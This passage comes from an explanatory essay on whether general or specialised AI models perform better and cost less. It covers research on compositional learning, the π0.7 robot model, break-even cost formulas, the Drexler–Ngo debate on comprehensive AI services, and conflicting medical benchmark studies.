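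The proposed explanation is that the first layer computes the four simple parities and a later layer combines them, so the network never has to learn the parity of 16 bits directly. If so, a second hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) should help, and it did. With only one, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took longer. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's total of about 25,600 parameters did not help, and only 16 of 40 networks succeeded. These counts are not very far apart for 40 runs of each kind, but the difference in speed was much clearer.

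This explanation is incomplete, though, because the simple subtasks also helped a network with only one hidden layer, which has no second hidden layer in which to combine the parts. The subtasks may help partly by revealing which 16 of the 64 bits matter, regardless of how the network then combines them.

Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is fairly contrived and that they do not know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. In many domains, developers can train a narrow model on that domain's data alone. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

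The networks also needed only four extra tasks, all of them parts of the fifth. Anyone who knew this could train a specialist on just those five tasks, or train broadly and then try to prune the network down to a specialist, as in the same paper's experiments. But nobody has a complete list of the parts of a skill like debugging a program. Broad training data can include those parts without anyone having to identify them.

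### Which skills need simpler ones first

Parity is an extreme case, but theorists have proved a similar result for a task closer to ordinary reasoning. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, give the example of working out on what day John plays, given that he plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. The answer combines two facts from the prompt with one from memory, that a quarterback plays football. In their formal version, the model starts from an item $x$, one of $N$, and follows a chain of $k$ double steps:

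$$f(x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a fixed one-to-one rule for getting from one item to the next, which the model must memorise during training. Each $\sigma_i$ is the same kind of rule, but the prompt supplies it.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent this function with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, which is only five for a chain of 16. Each layer after the first joins two stretches of the chain, doubling the distance covered. But a network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. Wang and colleagues prove that if a learner trains only on full-length chains, the number of examples or the amount of computation it needs grows exponentially with $k$. The proof applies to a broad class of learning methods that theorists use to model gradient descent. If the data also include chains of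 length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$, the number of examples gradient descent needs grows only as a fixed power of $N$ and $k$.

This guarantee holds whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed together from the start. The second case is more relevant to language models, because developers do not usually sort pretraining text by difficulty.

Models can learn some multi-step skills without training on simpler tasks first. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) considers models whose only training signal is whether the final answer is right. If each correct intermediate choice raises the chance of a correct answer, a model can learn the whole chain without supervision of the steps. If partial progress doesn't raise that chance, learning may take exponential time. Simpler tasks should therefore matter most for skills where an almost correct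 method does no better than guessing.

### The right tasks or just more variety

Broad training might also help because varied data make training easier, whether or not one task is part of another. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that a model has to infer from examples in its prompt. Training on such tasks often goes through a long plateau, during which the loss hardly falls, before the model suddenly improves. Training on several tasks at once shortened the plateaus and made each task easier to learn.

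Experiments with arithmetic suggest that the choice of tasks matters as well. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a small transformer had to be to learn a given operation. One of the hardest was addition modulo $n$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $n$, so 9 + 7 is 6 modulo 10. Models trained on hard operations together with easier ones, such as picking the largest number, could learn the hard ones with two to seven times fewer parameters. The extra tasks reduced the capacity the network needed, whereas extra languages used up capacity in Conneau's multilingual models.

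Not every combination worked. Training on a second hard operation, which alternately adds and subtracts, did not help networks learn addition, although the two calculations look alike. Training on multiplication modulo $n$ helped with addition only when $n$ was not prime. In that case, networks that learned multiplication, alone or with addition, represented numbers in groups based on their remainders when divided by the factors of $n$. Networks that learned only addition showed little of this grouping.

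In another experiment, Both and colleagues replaced the addition table with a random one, which removed any connection with the size or divisibility of numbers. Learning to pick the largest and the middle number now made "addition" harder, and the model needed about twice as many parameters. If variety alone explained the gains, it should have helped here too.

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares two models trained on prompts with the same total number of examples. The first model's prompts contained examples of two simple functions, followed by examples of their combination. The second model's prompts contained only examples of the combination. The first model was more reliable on combinations that were not in its training data.

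All of these experiments used artificial tasks. The evidence from ordinary language models is mostly about the order in which skills appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters at many points during pretraining, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composites. One composite is to write the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached a fixed level of accuracy no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it reached that level before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both. The order was similar across models, even those with different training data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order.

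This pattern would appear if models build hard skills from simple ones, but also if they learn every skill separately and the composite skills are just harder. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to remove examples of the simple skills from the pretraining data and check whether models still learn the composite ones, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity.

### A robot model trained on good and bad examples

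Broad training can also be tested outside text and arithmetic, in robotics. In April 2026, the American start-up Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a single model that controls several kinds of robot. The technical report, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), describes a model with about 5 billion parameters. It starts from a version of Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, and adds a part with 860 million parameters that produces the robot's movements.

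The training data include demonstrations by human operators on many robots, recordings of earlier models at work, public robot data sets, first-person videos of people doing tasks, and images and text from the web. Many of the recordings show slow or clumsy work, and some show failures.

Simply mixing all this together causes interference. Two recordings may begin with the same view of a shirt, but one continues with a quick, neat fold and the other with a slow, messy one. A model trained on both learns a blend of the two, and because the inputs are identical, extra parameters do not help. The developers therefore made the inputs different by adding a description of each recording to its prompt, with the current step, the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistake. Some prompts also included pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. When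 the robot is working, the prompt always specifies top quality, no mistakes and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings of that task reach.

To test the descriptions, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Performance kept improving as worse recordings were added if the training included descriptions of speed, quality and mistakes, but could decline without them.

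### One model against the company's own specialists

Physical Intelligence had already used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate specialists for folding laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes. π0.7 had similar success rates on all of these tasks without being fine-tuned for any of them. It also completed more items per hour than the specialists when building boxes and folding button-up shirts, the hardest type of laundry. On other jobs, such as peeling vegetables and slicing a zucchini, it did nearly as well as specialists fine-tuned with supervised learning.

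The developer ran these tests on its own models. The generalist was also trained on recordings from the specialists' reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues left out the recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did worse on all the laundry, espresso and box tasks. So one model can take over the skills of several specialists without losing much to interference, but the experiment gives no reason to think the company could have skipped the specialists. The specialists also benefited from broad training, since each was fine-tuned from an earlier generalist.

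### Tasks with no examples of their own

A model that can combine skills should be able to do some tasks it has no examples of. One test of π0.7 used a pair of UR5e arms, which are large, heavy industrial arms. The company had no recordings of them folding laundry, and most of its folding data came from much smaller robots. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts when guided by goal pictures from a second model.

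For comparison, ten operators worked the same arms by remote control. They had long experience with the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the large one, and each got three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a score that counts partial progress, they got 90.9% and the model got 85.6%. With about 30 human attempts, the margin of error on their success rate is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so we can conclude only that the operators and the model performed comparably.

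π0.7 adapted its grasp to the large arms instead of just replaying the small robot's movements. Operators of the small robot often tilted its gripper to grasp the cloth, but π0.7 had the large arms grasp it from straight above, which suits them better.

The air-fryer test is more disputed. Physical Intelligence states in *π0.7* (2026), the blog post announcing the model, that it collected no demonstrations of the task, which was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, from opening the air fryer to closing it, but in those runs the model supplied only the movements and not the plan. The developers then used the person's instructions to train a version of π0.7 that issues the steps itself, and the robot did about as well as it had with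 a person.

After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and some footage in DROID, a public data set. The company considers these recordings quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID footage a robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The model may therefore have recalled a similar recording instead of combining separate skills.

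Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much training data, they cannot be certain which tasks are new to the model, and that it may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. They answer that compositional generalisation consists of such remixing, and that whether a behaviour is truly new makes little practical difference. That answer is fair for someone who only wants the task done, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation of why generalists do well. A model that combines skills may still succeed at a task with no close match in its training data, where a model that depends on such matches will fail.

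One experiment separates variety from quantity by comparing two models, one trained without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and the other without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks that had no training data of their own. The most varied fifth is also where a near-copy of a test task is most likely to be, so the result is compatible with both recall and composition.

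A cleaner test would remove every recording that involves an air fryer and train two models. The first would get new recordings of the separate skills, such as opening drawers, picking up vegetables and pushing things shut. The second would get the same number of equally varied recordings of unrelated skills, to control for the general benefit of variety that Kim and colleagues found. If only the first model could then load the sweet potato, neither the amount nor the variety of data could explain the difference, and the model could not have copied the task from a recording of an air fryer.

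## Training and running costs

Even if a collection of specialists could match a generalist on every task, it would usually cost more to build, because a generalist spreads one large expense across many tasks. Specialists are usually cheaper to run, though, because each can be smaller.

### Paying once for many tasks

Suppose a developer wants to cover $T$ tasks. A specialist built from scratch costs $S$, so the collection costs $TS$. A generalist costs $G$ once, plus a smaller amount $A$ to adapt it to each task. The generalist is cheaper when

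$$G + TA < TS, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad T > \frac{G}{S - A}$$

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a hypothetical example in which automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a generalist costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Tasks | Specialists from scratch | One generalist, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
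| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The example is biased towards the generalist because it assumes that a model for every task costs slightly less than a model for one, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this. If the generalist cost $100 trillion, a hundred times as much as a specialist, it would still be cheaper than separate specialists for more than 100 tasks. A developer with only five tasks would then be better off with specialists, unless it could rent or download a generalist that somebody else had paid for.

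The more important assumption is that $S$ is large. Training each model from scratch wasted little in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but it wastes a great deal if the model for every task must first be trained to read.

### Paying for every query

A dense model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the computation. Let $c_g$ be the generalist's cost per query, $c_s$ the specialist's, and $B$ the cost of building the specialist. The specialist has paid for itself once the number of queries $N$ satisfies

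$$N > \frac{B}{c_g - c_s}$$

A specialist model that costs $90,000 and saves $0.009 per query pays for itself after 10 million queries. That takes ten days at a million queries a day, or about 27 years at a thousand a day.

The saving depends heavily on which generalist the specialist replaces. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) lists providers' per-token prices in May 2026. The table applies them to a query with 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. It assumes an 8-billion-parameter specialist that runs at the listed price of a standard model of that size, or $0.00024 per query.

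| Generalist replaced | Its cost per query | Saving per query | Queries to repay $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0090 | $0.0088 | about 10 million |
| Llama 3.3-70B | $0.0021 | $0.0019 | about 48 million |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.00054 | $0.0003 | 300 million |
| GPT-oss-20B | $0.00018 | none | never |

GPT-oss-20B stores more parameters than the specialist but is cheaper to run, because it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. So a specialist has to compete with the cheapest generalist that does the job well enough, which may not be the strongest one.

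The saving from using a specialist can also shrink as prices change. If it starts at $0.009 per query and halves every year, a specialist that handles a million queries a year would save $9,000 in the first year and at most $18,000 in total, so it would never recover its $90,000 cost. Special-purpose chips had the same problem while ordinary processors were improving quickly.

### Many services or one general model

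Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) appeared when most useful AI systems were still narrow. Drexler forecast that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with its own task, including services that develop new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Much of the report is about safety, but it also makes the engineering claim that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine focused ones. If such a combination could do everything a single general agent could, there would be little reason to build the agent. Drexler also argues that pooling experience in one place speeds up learning and spreads its cost, as when a fleet of self-driving cars shares its data. That argument later became one of the main reasons to prefer generalists.

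Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. But he doubted that a collection of services would stay competitive, because many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between a service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be cheaper to build those once, in a single system that could also pick up new tasks without retraining.

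That last point is the argument for a large $G$ and a small $A$. Ngo made it before there was much evidence for it, and it has held up well. He was less accurate about how general ability would develop. He considered it plausible that deep learning would keep succeeding at separate tasks with plenty of data, without learning to reason in general ways. He also thought that broad ability would probably come from agents that learn by acting in open-ended environments. The first widely useful generalists instead learned mostly by predicting text.

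In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave arguments for both general and specialist systems. In favour of specialists, he observed that it was easier to build a separate system for each Atari game than one that played them all. He also noted that larger organisms tend to have more specialised cells, and more complex economies tend to have more specialised workers.

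Training costs are a weaker reason for specialization in AI models than in people. Every new doctor has to spend years learning medicine, so it would be wasteful for each of them to learn law as well. A developer trains a model once and can then copy its parameters almost for free, although breadth still makes each copy more expensive to run.

Garfinkel's first reason for generality was scarce data. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer might be to train it only on them. Since there are only 154, it helps to train on English in general first. His second reason was uncertainty. Someone who does not know which tasks will come up may prefer using one system that can attempt them all to finding the right specialist each time. His third reason was coordination. Three people who cook a meal together have to decide who does what, and this can take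 more effort than specialisation saves.

He noted that the argument from scarce data supports broad training but not necessarily broad use. Most small specialists now start out as broadly trained models. He suggested that Drexler's side could answer the other two reasons by arguing that automated research might become very good at producing and coordinating new specialists on demand, but he was unsure whether this was convincing. Such research would lower $S$ and make coordination easier, but it would not create data that nobody has.

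Barnett gave his example as part of a later revision of Drexler's picture. He thought the 2019 report had suggested that developers would train a separate model for each job, though Drexler may not have meant this. A shared generalist also changes the timing of automation. If every task needs its own trillion dollars, automation starts with the most profitable tasks and spreads slowly. If the first $999 billion pays for a model that all the tasks share, little happens until somebody spends it, and then many tasks quickly become cheap to automate. Barnett added that generality is a matter of degree, so the change might be less sudden than in his example.

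He expected running costs to keep specialists in use. A company would adapt a generalist to a task and then compress it as far as the task allowed. Translation might need only a small model, while running a company might need all the breadth available. This was the clearest account in the dispute because it separated the cost of training from the cost of use. Its weak point is that it fixes the adaptation cost, $A$, at $1 billion. In practice $A$ varies enormously between tasks, and for some tasks no amount of fine-tuning makes a small model good enough.

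In a 2023 reassessment of his own views, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he pointed out that developers were adapting general models to particular roles through fine-tuning and prompts, which made the models cheaper and more reliable in those roles. General ability had therefore made specialisation easier. Drexler was right that AI would reach users largely as a range of services, but wrong to expect a specialised system behind each one.

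### Small models for repetitive work

The strongest current case for specialists concerns AI agents, which may call a language model many times to complete one job. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that most of these calls use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. The agent's software also has to read each answer, so it helps if the model always writes in one format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning. By "small" they mean a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

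Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to serve as one with 70 to 175 billion. Most of that range reflects size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. They also estimated the share of calls that a small specialist could handle in three open-source agents: about 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs by looking at the screen. These shares are judgements about the kind of work each agent does, as the researchers did not swap the models and measure the results.

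Taken together, the two estimates imply a smaller saving than "10 to 30 times cheaper" suggests. If a fraction $f$ of calls moves to a model that costs $1/k$ as much, the bill falls to

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{k}$$

of its original size. With $f = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, that is 64%. With $f = 0.7$ and $k = 30$, it is 32%. The agent's owner therefore saves between about a third and two thirds, provided that all calls cost the same to begin with. The calls left to the large model are probably longer than average, which would reduce the saving further.

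*Exstill* (2026), a report that presents a new chip for running language models, extends the argument to safety filters, which give each message one of a fixed set of labels, and draft models, which guess the next few tokens a particular larger model will produce. Its authors have a product to promote, but the examples are good because both jobs are narrow. A filter may also have to check every message a service receives, so it could quickly repay the cost of building it.

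One of the two main objections Belcak and colleagues discuss is that a larger model will always beat a smaller one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that such comparisons leave out fine-tuning, and that a model that is cheap to run can use more computation per answer, for instance by making several attempts.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested how much extra attempts help on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The small general model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42% of attempts, against 73% for the larger GLM-5.2. With 32 attempts per task, the small model solved 85% of the tasks at least once, but when it had to pick its own best attempt, it picked a correct one only 54% of the time. At a tenth to a thirtieth of GLM-5.2's price per attempt, the small model's 32 attempts would cost as much as one to three by GLM-5.2, and the result would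 still be worse. Retrying is much better value when something else can check the answers, such as a reliable set of software tests.

The other objection is that specialists may leave expensive hardware idle. A popular generalist can keep its servers busy with requests from many customers, while a server reserved for one specialist sits unused whenever nobody needs that specialist's task done. The specialist's owner may also have to hire people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help, but they accept that which option is cheaper depends on the case.

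### What a completed task costs

A hospital example shows how much idle hardware can matter. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B to read head-scan reports and label how recent any bleeding was. It did about as well as GPT-4o. They put its running cost at $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, and its building cost at about $6. By the formula above, the savings cover the building cost after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year for three years.

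The $6 covers a single training run and the labels that GPT-4o supplied for 2,000 training reports. It doesn't include pay for the doctors who labelled another 200 reports by hand or for the people who set up the system. If setup took an engineer one week and cost $4,000, the hospital would need to process about 1.8 million reports to recover that cost.

The running cost also assumes that an $8,000 GPU processes 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital that bought the GPU for this task alone and processed 100,000 reports a year would pay about $0.027 per report, eleven times GPT-4o's price. It would need to process about 1.1 million a year to break even on the hardware. Sharing the GPU with other work would avoid most of this problem. The hospital may also prefer to run its own model so that patient data stays in the building and the model changes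 only when the hospital changes it.

Sometimes the saving is too small to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports that a medical agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model costs $0.0072 per case, compared with $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 10,000 cases a year, the difference is $38 to $56, although the paper calls it material.

Labels can be a larger expense than computing. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a small open model that chooses from a list of options, and compared it with Jev, a commercial model that does the same. In three of four further domains, Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to do about as well as Jev. At a hypothetical 50 cents per label, that is $125 to $4,000. In the fourth domain, fact-checked political statements, none of the amounts he tried was enough. The input lacked the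 information needed to judge the statements, and more labels could not supply it.

Small models do not always need fine-tuning to be economical. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open models on agent tasks without adapting any of them. The best, gemma4:26b, completed 60% of the tasks, practically the same as GPT-5. It cost $0.0022 per completed task on a computer the user owned, against $0.0327 for GPT-5. On a rented cloud GPU, the same model's cost advantage fell from fifteenfold to about threefold. The result supports using small models more than it supports using specialists, because gemma4:26b is a small generalist. On the longest planning tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time and gemma4:26b never did, so gemma4:26b has no meaningful cost per completed task there.

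The cost of a task also can't be judged from token prices alone, because models use different numbers of tokens. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with five cheaper models from the same companies. The frontier models used fewer tokens at every level of difficulty, and only 42% as many on the easiest tasks, but they still cost two to three times as much per attempt. On the easiest tasks, this implies that their tokens were roughly five to seven times as expensive, so comparing token prices alone would have exaggerated the saving from using the cheaper models.

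The choice of frontier model affects quality as well as cost. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored slightly above one frontier model and below another.

### A specialist for one person

Some arguments for specialists don't depend on cost. *Position: Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists*, presented at ICML 2026, defines a specialist by how closely it fits one user and their surroundings. Its examples are agents that handle a person's everyday tasks on the web, wearable assistants that predict what the wearer will do next, and household robots. Such a model might do many different tasks, so it can be a generalist in the sense used so far. The paper's main argument is that the most important data come from the assistant's interactions with its user, which begin only after it is put to work. Developers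 can't include these data in pretraining, whatever their budget.

This is a good argument for adapting to the user, but a generalist can adapt without changing its parameters if its prompt includes a record of the user's habits. At GPT-4o's listed price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 10,000 tokens of personal history would add $0.025 to every query, nearly three times the cost of the example query above. Training the model on this history avoids that expense but has to be repeated as the habits change.

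A personal specialist also serves only one person, whose savings have to exceed the cost of building and updating it. Someone who makes 100 queries a day and saves $0.009 on each saves about $330 a year. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a method that may be cheap enough. A large model searches once for a good configuration of an assistant that runs on the user's own device, at a cost of $15.60 for each benchmark in the study. Sending the same queries to Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $0.009 each. At 100 queries a day, the search costs 2.5 times as much as Opus if the assistant is used for a week, but about a twenty-first as much if it is used for a year. These figures exclude the cost of running the assistant on the device.

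### Why small specialists start from a generalist

Most of these specialists could not have been built without a generalist. Mansuri and colleagues' model used two. Gemma supplied the starting parameters, and GPT-4o supplied the training labels. Gemma could already do the task fairly well before fine-tuning, scoring 0.67 on a scale where GPT-4o scored 0.85, because it had learned to read English and picked up some medicine in pretraining. In the terms of multitask theory, Gemma already had the shared representation, so fine-tuning on the 2,000 reports was needed mainly to learn the task's own function.

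The method Belcak and colleagues recommend for replacing large models with small ones also starts with a large model. A company records the calls its agent makes to the large model, removes private information and groups similar requests. It then fine-tunes a small pretrained model for each group, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and may also use distillation from the large model. As the work changes, the company repeats the process with new records.

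When Mansuri and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training reports as well as label them, the resulting models did no better than Gemma without fine-tuning, so they needed real reports. The successful specialist also shared GPT-4o's main weakness, recognising old bleeding. A model that learns only to copy its teacher has little chance of correcting such errors.

A hypothetical example combines the two cost formulas. Suppose there are ten tasks with 100 million queries each. Training a generalist costs $100 million, training a specialist from scratch costs $20 million, and adapting the generalist into a small specialist costs $90,000. Each query costs $0.0092 on the generalist and $0.0002 on a specialist.

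| Approach | Building | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists from scratch | $200 million | $0.2 million | $200.2 million |
| One generalist for everything | $100 million | $9.2 million | $109.2 million |
| Ten specialists adapted from one generalist | $100.9 million | $0.2 million | $101.1 million |

Adapted specialists are cheapest because they share the training cost and are cheap to run. With only 500,000 queries per task, however, the generalist would be cheaper, because running it would cost $46,000, while adapting it ten times would cost $900,000.

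A company that downloads an open model does not pay the $100 million training cost, which makes adaptation even more attractive to the company, but someone still has to pay it. If small specialists took over most of the easy, high-volume work, the developers of generalists would have to recover their training costs from fewer queries, higher prices on hard tasks, or some other business. Specialists would then take customers from the models they are built on, much as special-purpose chips take sales from general-purpose processors.

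## Generalists and specialists compared on the same tasks

A specialist can replace a generalist on a task only if it performs about as well. Researchers have tested this directly in several fields and reached different conclusions, partly because they controlled for different factors. In medicine, two teams got opposite answers to almost the same question in 2026.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

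*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with specialised AI tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. A revised version, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, compared three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two of these tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. This is a best-available comparison, because the researchers used each system as its maker offered it and did not match them for size or cost.

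The general-purpose models led on two public benchmarks. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the two medical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

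Public questions are a weak test, though, because the answers may have been in the general models' training data. One reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in the design (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on what physicians had asked. Three physicians from a panel of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general-purpose models again did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved in the study, found these ratings among the study's most compelling evidence. She also pointed out that the general models write more fluently, which helps them in such a ranking.

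The makers of both tools rejected the result. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had been trained on the benchmark questions and that the researchers had hidden a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to OpenEvidence for a competing in-house product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the result. The researchers had released their grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set.

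A later preprint reached the opposite conclusion. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions from practising physicians. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers and said which was better, or that they were equally good. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main score for each system was

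$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

which is 100% for a system that always wins and −100% for one that always loses.

| System | Win difference on accuracy | Win difference on clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

The 95% interval for OpenEvidence's accuracy score ran from 18.4% to 30.8%, so chance does not plausibly explain its lead. GPT-5.5 may have scored poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its pairs, and every system had a positive accuracy score in the pairs where its own answer was longer. The other three systems wrote answers of similar length, so length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini.

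No OpenEvidence employees wrote the preprint, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians. The questions came from OpenEvidence users, and about half of the graders had accounts with the company. Graders without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. The first study had the reverse problem, because its 100 real questions came from physicians who were using a general-purpose model, as the software vendor iatroX notes in *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. In both studies, the winner was the type of system that the doctors had originally written their questions for.

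The choice of questions cannot fully explain the different results, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored well below all three general models on it in the first study, but had an accuracy win difference of 14.1% on the HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used. One difference is that HealthBench normally awards points against a fixed list of criteria, whereas the physicians in the second study chose the better of two answers. The first study also used AI models as judges, but when Feng and colleagues showed AI judges the same pairs as the physicians, the judges generally picked the same best system, but ranked the rest differently. The products had also changed between the two studies.

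Neither type of system appears to have a large, general lead in answering doctors' questions. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general-purpose model for difficult cases. We also can't learn much about narrow training from either study. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, which a company could also add to a general-purpose model.

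### Medical images at nearly equal size

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an equal-size comparison. The study tested 18 models that take both images and text, using 12 sets of medical images. It grouped the models into families so that most specialists could be compared with a generalist of similar design and size. In one pair, both models had 7 billion parameters. In another, the generalist had 4.3 billion and the specialist had 5.0 billion.

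In the diagnosis tests, the score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the other tests, the score is the share of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about images that a model answered correctly. The table gives the average difference between generalists and specialists, with 95% intervals. Positive values mean the generalists scored higher.

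| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Both types as released | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Adapted generalists against specialists as released | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both types adapted, on kinds of image the specialists had not trained on | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

Without adaptation, the specialists were ahead, though for diagnosis the interval for the difference includes zero. A little task-specific training put the generalists ahead by a larger margin. For diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output features. In multitask notation, they kept the shared representation $h$ and learned a new $f_j$ for each task. On one set of chest X-rays, this raised the generalists' average score from 0.504, which is close to chance, to 0.845.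 The features these models had learned from ordinary web images therefore already contained much of the information needed for radiological diagnosis, but the models could not use it without further training.

However, the comparison behind the largest effect is uneven, because the adapted generalists had trained on examples from the same data set as the test and the specialists had not. A fairer test would adapt both types to the kinds of images the specialists were trained on. In its main comparisons, the study adapts both types only for images outside the specialists' training, where the generalists' advantage is small.

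The models also sometimes differ in size. Zhong and colleagues argue that the mismatches mostly handicap the generalists, and one specialist has more than four times as many parameters as its general counterpart. But BLIP-2, a generalist with 1.17 billion parameters, is about six times as large as the largest specialist in its family. On a small set of eye photographs, BLIP-2 scored 0.867 after adaptation, against 0.813 for the best adapted specialist. The three adapted generalists averaged 0.779, so the other two averaged about 0.735. With only 56 test images, even the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

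Specialists outperformed generalists in an older comparison of equal-size language models. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) tested medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters against Llama 2 models of the same sizes. The medical models did better on every clinical reasoning test.

### Programming contests

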